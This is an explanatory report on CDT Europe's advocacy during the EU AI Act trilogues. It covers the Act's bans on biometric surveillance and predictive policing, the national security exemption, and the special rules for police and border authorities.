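# CDT Europe's positions during the EU AI Act trilogues

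## CDT Europe and the negotiations on the AI Act

CDT Europe is the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation based in Washington, D.C. In 2023, the institutions of the European Union negotiated the final text of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which sets rules for AI systems in business and in much of government. CDT Europe asked for strong bans on biometric surveillance, such as scanning faces in public places, and opposed a broad exemption for national security. It also wanted people affected by AI systems to have rights they could use, including a right to complain and a right to a remedy.

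CDT Europe got some of what it wanted. When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, CDT Europe's counsel and the director of its Equity and Data programme, called the law "a mixed bag" for human rights advocates. She welcomed the prominence of privacy and other human rights in the text, but said it contained too many exemptions, which could let harmful systems reach people who are already vulnerable, "such as at borders". The CDT newsletter that carried her comment, *The EU's AI Act Is Finalized; a Mixed Bag for Human Rights*, warns that the exemptions for facial recognition threaten to "swallow the rule" and that governments could over-exploit the one for national security.

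### The organisation

CDT Europe is legally separate from CDT in Washington, but the two are closely linked. According to its *Europe Office* page, CDT Europe is an international non-profit under Belgian law with its own board, and 2020 was its first full year of operation. CDT's *Advancing Democratic Values in a Digital World* (2020) describes a single group, "based in Brussels and headquartered in Washington". CDT Europe (2025) presented itself as part of "CDT Global", which has offices in both cities. The two organisations share a website, and CDT Europe's publications on the AI Act are sometimes written on behalf of "CDT" and sometimes on behalf of "CDT Europe".

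CDT Europe names five funders for 2022, the year before the negotiations: the Open Society Foundations, Civitates (a philanthropic initiative for democracy in Europe), the European AI & Society Fund, the Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation. It accepts no donations from private companies, which matters because it lobbies on a law that regulates them. It states this rule for itself, not for the Washington organisation. It also says that funders have no influence over its priorities or written work.

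### A law built on categories of risk

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act as a product safety law. At a March 2024 conference summarised in The Future of Free Speech's *Symposium on AI and Digital Regulation*, Lidiya Simova, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, said that AI differs from other products because of its effects on people and its possible use by police and courts. Richard Wingfield, a business consultant, said at the same event that companies had at first struggled to tell whether the law's goal was product safety or human rights.

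Duties under the Act depend on how risky a use of AI is. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan (2024), in *A Series on the EU AI Act*, count eight banned practices in the final text. Social scoring is one; real-time facial recognition by police in public places is another, though with exceptions. Below the bans come high-risk systems, which companies may sell only under added duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs testing under other EU law. More often the reason is the area of use. Annex III to the Act lists eight areas:

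- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The Commission's draft treated every use listed in the annex as high-risk. Parliament and Council both added a further test, and under the final Act the provider first assesses whether its own system poses a significant risk. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Most other systems face light duties or none, apart from transparency rules for things like chatbots and manipulated images. Rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were added during the negotiations.

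Duties also depend on an organisation's role. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. The provider has more duties. It must manage risks, check data quality, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. The deployer must monitor the system and keep logs. Fines for breaching these duties run up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for banned practices up to €35 million or 7%.

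CDT Europe disliked the AI Act's risk-based structure as well as some of its provisions. It had "consistently cautioned" against regulating by risk and argued for a rights-based approach instead (Ceraulo and Reis, *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, July 2023). Risk categories keep burdens proportionate, so a spam filter does not need the same paperwork as a system that helps decide asylum claims. But they also make a person's protection depend on how a system is classified, and someone wronged by a system in the wrong category has little legal basis for a complaint. By the summer of 2023, neither Parliament nor Council was proposing to give up the categories. CDT Europe could still hope to add rights to a risk-based law, which is why it put so much emphasis on complaints and on fundamental rights impact assessments, in which a deployer sets out in writing, before using a high-risk system, how the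 system may affect people's rights.

### How a trilogue works

The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Each first settles its own position, and the two then negotiate the final text with the Commission in a closed meeting called a trilogue. Between the few political rounds, officials hold technical meetings to work through the articles in a long four-column table, which shows the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and the draft agreement. Rows are marked green when they are ready for the politicians to confirm and red when the politicians still have to decide them.

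Spain took over the Council's six-month rotating presidency in July 2023 and negotiated on behalf of all the member states. To offer concessions beyond its mandate, it had to get a revised one from the Permanent Representatives Committee, which is made up of the member states' ambassadors.

Trilogues are not held in public. CDT Europe called them "an opaque process with little room for civil society consultation" and asked the AI Act negotiators to consult outside experts. The civil liberties group Statewatch described the talks as secret and as another barrier for organisations trying to influence them.

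### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council unanimously agreed on its negotiating position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022, and Parliament voted on its own text on 14 June 2023.

Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in the June issue of *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, compared Parliament's and the Council's texts and found the positions converging only on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI before sale. Parliament wanted a full ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which identifies people at a distance, as cameras capture them, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Council would have let police use it to investigate any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years, and it did not count border areas as public spaces. Parliament also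 added bans on predictive policing and on several uses of emotion recognition. It required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and it gave individuals a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a national authority. The Council's text required no such assessment, and it exempted police and migration authorities from registering their high-risk systems in a public EU database. The two also disagreed on the definition of AI, with Parliament proposing a much broader one.

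CDT Europe sided with Parliament on most of these points, but it thought both definitions of AI were vague enough to leave dangerous loopholes. It credited both Parliament and the Council with moving towards a right to a remedy, which the Commission had left out. Ceraulo and Reis also warned that Parliament's position on biometrics was fragile, because the centre-right European People's Party had already tried to put exceptions back in and the Council was sure to push for more.

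At the first trilogue, held on 14 June immediately after Parliament's vote, the negotiators did little more than state their priorities. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Presidency note of 24 November, records what followed. On 18 July the negotiators agreed on some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on support for innovation. On 2 and 3 October they tried but failed to settle which systems count as high-risk. On 24 October they agreed on how to classify these systems, but not on the bans or the rules for police.

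The same note lists twelve topics for the fifth round, due to start on 6 December. They include the bans, the exceptions for law enforcement, the national security exception and the fundamental rights impact assessment. Most of what CDT Europe had campaigned on was therefore still undecided twelve days before the final round.

That round took more than 37 hours over three days. As Agence Europe reported, the first session ran for 22 hours and dealt with general-purpose AI, where Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed over French, German and Italian pressure for codes of conduct. Prohibited practices and national security came up on the last day, Friday 8 December, and there the Council had the advantage. The negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight. The Presidency had told the ambassadors in November that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on the bans, so the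 Council would probably have been hard to move even if the bans had come up earlier, when members of Parliament would have been less tired.

The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, and two parliamentary committees endorsed it on 13 February. The full Parliament voted for it on 13 March, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

### How CDT Europe made its case

CDT Europe did much of its work in writing. In February 2023 it published an issue brief with recommendations on remote biometric identification. Biometric Update, a trade publication, concluded in *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* that the organisation had "lost its enthusiasm" for the Act because of its many exemptions and lack of a rights-based approach. In its monthly newsletter, the AI Bulletin, CDT Europe reported on the negotiations and made demands. In a September blog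 post it urged the negotiators to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, a call that Reis and Ceraulo (2023) repeated for a wider readership in *EU Tech Policy Brief*. It published explanatory papers once the text was settled. Six days after the plenary vote, CDT Europe co-hosted the conference where Lazaro Cabrera chaired a panel with Simova and Wingfield.

CDT Europe also worked with other groups. CDT's March 2024 newsletter describes an AI Coordination Group in which civil society leaders coordinated their advocacy strategies and joint efforts during the negotiations. However, CDT Europe did not sign everything the wider coalition published.

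The coalition's fullest list of demands is Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which appeared in July 2023 as the trilogues began. It calls for redress for affected people, limits on state surveillance, and resistance to lobbying by large technology companies. Thirteen organisations drafted it, and 150 are listed as drafters or signatories. CDT Europe is not among them. It is also not among the 115 signatories of Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* (2023), a statement of 19 September on police technology, or the fifteen signatories of ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter that the European Network Against Racism and others sent to the member states on 29 November.

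Like the July signatories, CDT Europe wanted a complaints mechanism and no special secrecy for police systems. But the coalition demanded a ban "without exception" on anyone using remote biometric identification in public spaces, whereas CDT Europe wanted to outlaw mass surveillance and would have allowed other uses case by case under strict rules. It is unclear whether this difference is why CDT Europe did not sign the July and September statements.

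CDT Europe signed EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), dated 8 December, the day the negotiators turned to bans and national security. The signatories accused member states of "extremist demands" and told Parliament's negotiators that no deal was worth "legitimising digital tools of oppression". Seventy organisations, including CDT Europe, signed a later version, *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), from the network European Digital Rights (EDRi).

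### Two verdicts on the same text

"A mixed bag" sounds mild after that letter, and milder still beside the coalition's own assessment of 3 April 2024, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The assessment takes "a much more critical stance" than the institutions celebrating the law, and goes through the law demand by demand. It lists eleven contributors from nine organisations, none of them from CDT Europe, although it also thanks all the organisations in the coalition in general terms.

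The coalition's and CDT Europe's verdicts on the Act differ less than the headlines suggest. The coalition also recognises gains, including accessibility requirements for high-risk systems, the impact assessments and a chapter on remedies. CDT Europe, for its part, could be sharply critical of specific provisions. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan doubted whether some of the prohibitions could be called prohibitions, given how broad their exceptions were. In May, in *A Series on the EU AI Act*, Lazaro Cabrera (2024) welcomed the Act's privacy protections but immediately raised "numerous concerns" about surveillance. Both the coalition and CDT Europe criticise the national security exemption, the exceptions for facial recognition and the treatment of people at borders.

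CDT Europe considered a ban full of exceptions weak. The coalition went further, fearing that such a ban could do harm by specifying when police may scan a crowd and thereby making the practice legitimate. Simova disagreed at the March conference, saying that the Act's protections on biometric identification were at least as robust as those in earlier EU legislation.

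## Bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing

The Commission's draft of the AI Act banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, except for certain listed purposes. CDT Europe published an issue brief on the ban, *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing*, in February 2023, while Parliament was still settling its position. CDT Europe objected to the exceptions. It also wanted the law to distinguish between scanning everybody and scanning one person, rather than between real-time identification and identification after the event.

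### Scanning everybody and scanning one person

CDT Europe used "untargeted scanning" to mean checking every face in a video feed for matches with a watchlist or database. Targeted scanning starts from a single face, as when a detective compares a shop camera's picture of a suspect with the faces in a database that the police may lawfully use. CDT Europe thought a targeted scan could never strictly happen in real time, because a person has to choose the face first. It can come close, for example when an officer photographs someone in the street and gets a result almost at once.

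Untargeted scanning lets police identify everyone at a protest or a mosque without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. CDT Europe called the distinction between real-time and later use "arbitrary" because identifying demonstrators from a recording the next day harms them as much as identifying them on the spot. It objected almost as strongly to the distinction between public and private places, because the draft ban did not cover facial recognition in homes and offices.

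"Arbitrary" is a little strong, since the member states gave a reason for treating real-time use more severely. They said its effects are immediate and officers have little chance to check or correct a match before they act on it. A false match on a live feed can lead to an arrest within minutes, whereas a detective with a recording has time to look at the picture again. But this reason only concerns mistakes, and CDT Europe was most worried about the protester whom the system identifies correctly.

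CDT Europe cited evidence of mistakes, including a wrongful arrest at London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 and findings that some algorithms were 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men, but its argument did not depend on them. It argued that even an unbiased system would perpetuate the existing disparities in policing.

It asked for a ban on untargeted facial recognition by police and a moratorium on targeted use until the law contained proper safeguards:

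- A court authorises the scan beforehand.
- The police show the judge good reasons to believe that the person has committed a serious crime listed in the law.
- A match is never the sole basis for an arrest.
- The defence learns that the police used the system, along with its settings, the photo they scanned, any changes they made to it, and the other matches that came back.

The last of these could matter a great deal at trial. If the system returned ten candidates and the police investigated only one, a defence lawyer would want to know about the other nine.

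The brief's closing recommendations are narrower than its argument. In them, CDT Europe asked members of Parliament to seek a ban only on untargeted real-time scanning in public. On its own, that ban would have left police free to film a crowd and identify everyone in it later, which CDT Europe had just described as equally harmful. The recommendations were probably narrower because the draft article covered only real-time use and members were voting on amendments to it. In June, Ceraulo and Reis repeated the demand without the words "real-time" and extended it to migration authorities.

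The wider coalition went further than CDT Europe, asking for a ban without exception on both real-time identification and post identification, which works from recordings. The September 2023 statement, coordinated by EDRi and reproduced in Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*, also extends the ban to border areas and the surroundings of migration detention centres. Such a ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a scan was targeted. But it appears to rule out searching a database for the face of a stabbing suspect recorded by a street camera, the use of facial recognition that is hardest to argue against. CDT Europe would have let a judge approve that search once the safeguards existed.

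### The governments' case for exceptions

The member states accepted much of the criticism of real-time scanning. In the recitals of its general approach (the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles), the Council of the European Union called the practice "particularly intrusive" and acknowledged that it could make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling. But it argued that exceptions were proportionate for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing child or stopping a terrorist attack, because the public interest outweighed the risk. It also argued that the law could keep those uses in check by limiting them in time and place and requiring a judge or independent authority to approve each one. Member states would not have to permit any of these uses.

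Most of this reasoning came from the Commission's draft. The Council's additions mostly widened the exceptions. They let police use real-time identification against threats to critical infrastructure and health. The draft already covered offences on the European arrest warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the Council added "other specific offences" with a maximum of at least five years.

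CDT Europe described this last addition as covering all offences that carry five years or more. That overstates it, since each country would have had to specify the offences in its own law. But CDT Europe was right that criminal codes differ, so the same act could justify scanning a crowd in one country but not in a neighbouring one. The threshold also refers to the maximum sentence, and courts often impose much less.

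The Council excluded prisons and border control areas from its definition of "publicly accessible spaces", and so from the ban, without giving a separate reason. Under its general test, a place is not public if laws on public safety or security restrict entry to specific, defined people. This test fits prisons well enough but fits border crossings poorly, because any traveller may turn up at one.

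The Council had the stronger argument on identity checks. It wanted to let police and border officers use their databases, without prior authorisation, to identify a person in front of them who refuses to give a name or cannot prove their identity. One of its examples is someone who cannot answer because of an accident. CDT Europe's safeguards, read literally, would have required a court order and grounds for suspecting the injured person of a serious crime.

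heise online's *AI Regulation* counts the German government among those calling for a general ban instead of one with exceptions, but reports that most member states were not persuaded. It also quotes Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, who objected that police are always looking for thousands of victims and suspects somewhere, so exceptions for finding them could justify permanent scanning. The Council answered that each authorisation must be limited in time and place, but how well this addresses the objection depends on how often judges refuse requests.

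### What Parliament won and gave up

Parliament's June 2023 position fully banned real-time identification in public. It also banned retrospective identification unless a judge had approved it and it was necessary for investigating a serious crime. Parliament's text required both conditions, which brought it close to CDT Europe's safeguards for targeted scanning, although Ceraulo and Reis presented the conditions as alternatives.

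In an August briefing, CDT Europe warned again that the outcome was still undecided. According to Biometric Update's summary of the briefing, *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*, CDT Europe wanted some uses, such as those at border crossings, to be strictly regulated rather than banned. If so, it was more flexible about borders than the coalition, which wanted the ban to cover border areas.

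Parliament's position weakened during the trilogues. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, a commentary written during the talks, reported that leaked documents showed an appetite for banning only real-time uses, and only by police. By November, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited real-time use in exchange for concessions elsewhere. The question was still open on the last day, when negotiators went back and forth between separate rooms over the safeguards for police, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*.

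In the deal, Parliament gave up its full ban on real-time identification and accepted conditions on post identification instead of a ban. The Council gave up the five-year clause and the reference to critical infrastructure, and agreed that a threat to people's safety must be imminent before police can rely on it. Reclaim Your Face, a civil society campaign against biometric mass surveillance, complained that the Act would leave most such practices legal.

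### What Article 5 allows

Lazaro Cabrera (2024), in *Pt. 2*, of CDT Europe's series on the Act, goes through the final rule. Article 5 bans real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes:

- to search for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
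- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence that is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, police need a national law that permits the use and sets out detailed rules. They must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. According to the article's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the authority may agree only if "objective evidence or clear indications" satisfy it that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, a deadline the general approach did not include. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

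Some of this resembles what CDT Europe had asked for. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, a match alone should never be the basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. This safeguard is nearly identical to CDT Europe's own. The Act did not adopt CDT Europe's position on scanning itself. It limits each use to confirming the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", but as Lazaro Cabrera points out, a real-time system has to scan everyone's face to find that individual. The Act thus treats this scanning as targeted, although CDT Europe had called it untargeted. Lazaro Cabrera also objects that the exception for serious crime does not require a verifiable link to an ongoing investigation.

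The border exclusion also remained, so the ban does not apply at border crossings, where Lazaro Cabrera considers people especially vulnerable and abuses hard to detect. However, the exclusion appears in a recital, which guides how courts read a law but cannot override its articles. A border crossing could well meet the articles' definition of a publicly accessible space, which leaves some room for a legal challenge.

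### Filming now, identifying later

The ban does not cover retrospective ("post") biometric identification, which counts as high-risk. Its main conditions are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full.

| | Real-time identification by police in public | Post identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One of the three in Article 5 | Any criminal offence or genuine threat of one, or a missing person |
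| Authorisation | For every use, beforehand or, if urgent, requested within 24 hours | For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, beforehand or within 48 hours; not for the first identification of a potential suspect |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting to regulators | After each use | Once a year, with records on request |
| Specific national law | Necessary | Not necessary |

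Lazaro Cabrera worries that police will film a protest and postpone the comparison to benefit from the lighter rules for post identification. Those rules apply only after a "significant delay". The Act does not specify how long that is, but waiting until the following week would presumably be enough.

If somebody smashes a shop window during a march, police cannot scan the crowd in real time to find the culprit, because breaking a window is not an Annex II offence. But a week later they can take a still of the culprit from their footage and search a database for the face. They need no authorisation, because this is the first identification of a potential suspect and it rests on facts directly linked to the offence. CDT Europe had wanted such searches to require a court order and to be limited to serious crimes.

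If the police have a name and want to find that person elsewhere in the footage, they need authorisation within 48 hours. Once they have it, though, they may use the software to compare every marcher's face with that person's.

Police cannot identify all 10,000 marchers out of curiosity. Article 26 forbids them to use post identification "in an untargeted way, without any link to a criminal offence" or to one of a few other grounds. "Any link" is loose wording, and a police force might argue that every marcher is a possible witness to the broken window. That argument should fail, because the same article limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. Even so, the Act uses "untargeted" more narrowly than CDT Europe, which considered a scan untargeted if it checked everybody, whatever the reason.

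Police who are refused authorisation for real-time use may also be able to try again under the rules for post identification. According to Recital 35, the duty to delete data after a refusal does not cover material they acquired lawfully under other legislation, so they could keep ordinary footage of a march.

The text and summary chart in Lazaro Cabrera's paper contradict each other on two of the rules in the table. The text states that post identification by public bodies requires an impact assessment, while the chart lists it as "Not required". The text is right, because Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out an assessment before they use almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. The chart is more accurate on authorisation. In the text, she writes that police need it in every case but one, whereas Article 26 requires it only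 for targeted searches for a suspect or convicted person.

### Predictive policing

CDT Europe's February brief did not cover predictive policing, meaning software that estimates who is likely to commit a crime, or where. The organisation took a public stand on it by signing the open letter of 8 December, in which EuroMed Rights and the other signatories accused governments of pushing to allow most forms of it. The general approach did not ban the practice and removed crime analytics from the list of high-risk uses. The ban in the final Act was therefore a gain for Parliament, though it was narrower than the one Parliament had voted for.

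Article 5 forbids systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit an offence. Police may not, for example, feed the ages, addresses and family circumstances of a town's residents into a program to get a list of likely burglars. But the ban does not apply to a system that supports a "human assessment" of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. If cameras have recorded a man's car near three burglaries, the police may use software to help them judge whether he was involved.

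Lazaro Cabrera concludes that the ban covers only predictions made "in a vacuum", and she fears that police will exploit the exception. The exception requires prior facts, which gives some protection because police need a reason to look at someone before they can use the software. She is also concerned about courts, where this requirement protects people much less. Verifiable facts already connect a defendant awaiting sentence to a crime, so a program that scores the risk of reoffending can nearly always count as supporting a human decision.

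The ban's wording concerns predictions about people, so a program that only forecasts where burglaries will happen appears to fall outside it. The coalition had wanted to prohibit systems that target neighbourhoods as well.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* lists only the workplace and school bans among the prohibitions. Police and border authorities may still use such systems, including AI "lie-detectors", under the rules for high-risk AI. The December letter's signatories had described these technologies as widely discredited. If they are right, the high-risk rules are a poor substitute for a ban, because documentation and human oversight cannot make the systems work.

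The Act also bans biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their faces or bodies, but only where it infers certain sensitive characteristics, including race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The list excludes gender, which the coalition had also named. The Act separately bans building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. This partly addresses CDT Europe's fear that police would stockpile images of faces, but it does not stop them from comparing footage with a database they already hold.

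### The bans in force

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are non-binding and Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines cover real-time identification, biometric categorisation and how these bans interact with other EU laws. The courts will ultimately decide what terms such as "significant delay" and "human assessment" mean.

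The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments signed on 8 July 2026, later added to the bans in Article 5. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its explanation for reopening the article concerns this material, not police surveillance.

The reach of the ban on real-time identification depends partly on national law. A country that passes no law keeps the ban without exceptions, and any country may adopt stricter rules than the Act's. Treaty opt-outs on justice and police matters exempt Denmark from the rules on real-time identification and Ireland from part of them. Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground* reports that the Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium has accused the country's Interior Ministry of trying to circumvent the Act with a proposal to legalise biometric surveillance at airports.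 The ban is awkward to apply at airports because it covers only publicly accessible spaces, which include the departure hall but not the passport desks.

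## The national security exemption and the special rules for police and border authorities

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its limits on live facial recognition therefore do not cover such uses, and it does not stop an intelligence service from using a system that it bans for others. CDT Europe feared that police would claim this exemption too. It also objected to lighter rules for police, migration and border authorities where the Act does apply.

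### How national security came into the text

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that a later compromise text from the Slovenian presidency of the Council left open whether the exclusion covered systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armed forces. It was also unclear whether peacekeeping and conflict prevention counted as military.

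The Council's general approach of December 2022 extended the exclusion to defence and national security, as some member states had wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, based on journalists' analysis of more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings, concluded that France had engineered amendments to the security rules.

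During the trilogues, Parliament and the Commission offered a compromise. As Amnesty International described it, the Act would have restated the division of powers between the EU and its member states without going beyond the EU treaties. Media reports at the time named France and Germany among the governments blocking the compromise.

The Council later moved some way towards this. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published a proposal that the Council presented during the December round. The proposal preserved the member states' powers over national security but excluded only systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The final Article 2(3) preserves those powers and also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Negotiators must therefore have put national security back into the exclusion in the last hours of the trilogue or in the technical drafting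 that followed. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) complained that the Presidency had pressed Parliament, after a night without sleep, to accept compromises on national security and policing that had not been discussed at any preparatory meeting.

The late change matters legally because an exclusion takes the systems out of the law altogether. If a law only preserves national powers, a court can still decide how far those powers reach.

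### What CDT Europe said and what it signed

During the talks, CDT Europe signed objections that other organisations had drafted. Ceraulo and Reis criticised the Council's exemptions for police and migration authorities in their June 2023 comparison of the negotiating texts, but did not mention the national security exemption.

CDT Europe then signed Amnesty International's open letter of 27 September 2023, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, drafted by ECNL, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Civic Forum. The signatories asked lawmakers to reject the Council's amendment to Article 2. They accepted that national security can sometimes justify restricting rights, but wanted each exception to the Act assessed case by case. As a warning, they cited the use of Pegasus spyware in some member states against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians. They did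 not specify who would carry out the assessments, which is a serious gap because the assessor would need access to secret operations.

In a late November letter, ENAR and others told the member states that a blanket exemption would be an "unjustifiably broad loophole". CDT Europe did not sign that letter, but it did sign the 8 December letter from EuroMed Rights and others, which also opposed "blanket national security exemptions". CDT Europe set out its own legal reasoning in May 2024, two months after Parliament approved the Act.

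### The Treaty and the Court of Justice

The governments based their case on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the Act, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, cites this article and the operational needs of national security work, which has its own national rules. For military AI, the recital adds that public international law is a more suitable framework, especially where lethal force is involved. The governments also had a practical reason to want an exemption, since without one an intelligence service would have to open its tools to a regulator whose main experience might be with consumer products or data protection.

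Lazaro Cabrera (2024) accepted in *Privacy and Surveillance* that national security is a matter for the member states. But she quoted the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which has held that the "mere fact" that a national measure protects national security does not exempt a country from EU law.

The quotation comes from the Privacy International case (C-623/17), which the Court decided in October 2020. British law allowed ministers to order telecommunications companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The British government argued that Article 4(2) placed these orders outside EU law. The Court held that the EU's ePrivacy Directive did apply, because the orders required private companies to process data, and that the directive did not permit the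 indiscriminate transfer of everyone's data.

The ePrivacy Directive also had a written exemption for state security, and the Court read it narrowly. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that, under the La Quadrature du Net ruling, the exemption covers only what the state does without involving private companies. But Article 2(3) of the AI Act applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a company working for an intelligence service. Vogiatzoglou, who had signed the December letter as an individual, argues that this contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act.

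That conclusion is doubtful. The Court held that a government cannot escape an EU law that applies to it just by invoking national security, but it did not hold that every EU law must apply to national security. Parliament and the Council can choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. CDT Europe's quotation is therefore better evidence against the claim that Article 4(2) required such a wide exemption. The Court had already allowed EU law to apply to companies that serve intelligence agencies, so the AI Act could probably have covered them too.

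Other laws still apply to some exempt systems. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights continue to apply if an intelligence service's system relies on personal data that an internet provider or the police collected. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds all member states and has no general exclusion for national security. However, none of these laws contains the AI Act's specific bans.

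### A terrorism suspect at a large event

Lazaro Cabrera was most concerned about police. She described a hypothetical case in which police use facial recognition to look for a terrorism suspect at a large event, which could count as either law enforcement or national security. She warned that police could avoid the Act's restrictions "simply by alluding to a national security purpose".

However, she quotes only the first part of Article 2(3), which preserves national powers. The second part, reproduced by ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, exempts systems only "where and in so far" as their marketing or use is "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Police looking for a terrorism suspect usually want to arrest and prosecute him, which is law enforcement. Preventing an attack is law enforcement too, because the Act's definition includes preventing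 threats to public security. A search that also serves law enforcement is not exclusively for national security, so the Act should apply. Recital 24 supports this reading, because under it the Act covers any use of a national security system for law enforcement, even a temporary one.

In this example, police might not gain much from claiming the exemption if national law permits live facial recognition. Article 5 would already let them search for terrorism suspects, so they would mainly avoid the authorisation, the impact assessment and the report to regulators. They would gain much more in a country without such a law, because the ban there has no exceptions.

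They would also gain more where Article 5 forbids a scan everywhere. Investigate Europe went too far in warning that police with national security concerns could "freely" target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. In La Quadrature du Net, the Court described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. A climate march would hardly qualify. The September letter's signatories were therefore not quite right that national security has no commonly accepted definition, but EU law defines public security in very similar terms, so the boundary between the two is difficult to draw.

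Recital 24 also helps CDT Europe's argument. Under it, a system marketed for law enforcement falls outside the Act when it is used for national security, whoever uses it. Police could therefore use their existing cameras and software and declare that a particular operation concerned only national security. A court could reject the claim, but only if someone found out about the operation. The wording is narrower than CDT Europe suggested, but abuse would be hard to detect because the Act requires no authorisation or report for an exempt use.

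Vogiatzoglou expects the exemption to have less effect in practice because security agencies often buy from companies that also supply the police. Under Recital 24, the provider of a system sold for both purposes must comply with the Act. This should improve the system's documentation and testing, but it does not restrict how an intelligence service uses the system. The ban on live facial recognition is a rule about use, so it would not protect people in a crowd whose faces an intelligence service scans.

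The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the bans stress that the exclusions from the Act, including the one for national security, must be interpreted narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) yet. The AI omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

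### A register that the public cannot see

The Act covers ordinary police and border work, so the Council sought separate exemptions from specific duties. The most contested exemption would have freed police, migration, asylum and border authorities from registering in the EU database of high-risk systems.

The European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, lobbied on the AI Act. According to an internal document quoted in Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, this lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the mandatory publication of AI systems that police use or develop.

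Ceraulo and Reis urged the negotiators to reject the waiver and called for police and migration authorities to be fully transparent about their use of AI. Criminals could use published information to evade the systems. That is a good reason to keep technical details and current operations secret, but a weaker one for hiding a police force's purchase of facial recognition software, which reveals little about whom the force is looking for.

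The result was a compromise that the Commission had proposed during the December round. Under Article 49(4), authorities must register their biometric, law enforcement and migration systems, but in a "secure non-public section" of the database. These entries also contain less information. For example, police do not have to include a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment, which other public bodies must include. A police force that uses AI to rank job applicants must still register it in the public section, like any other public employer.

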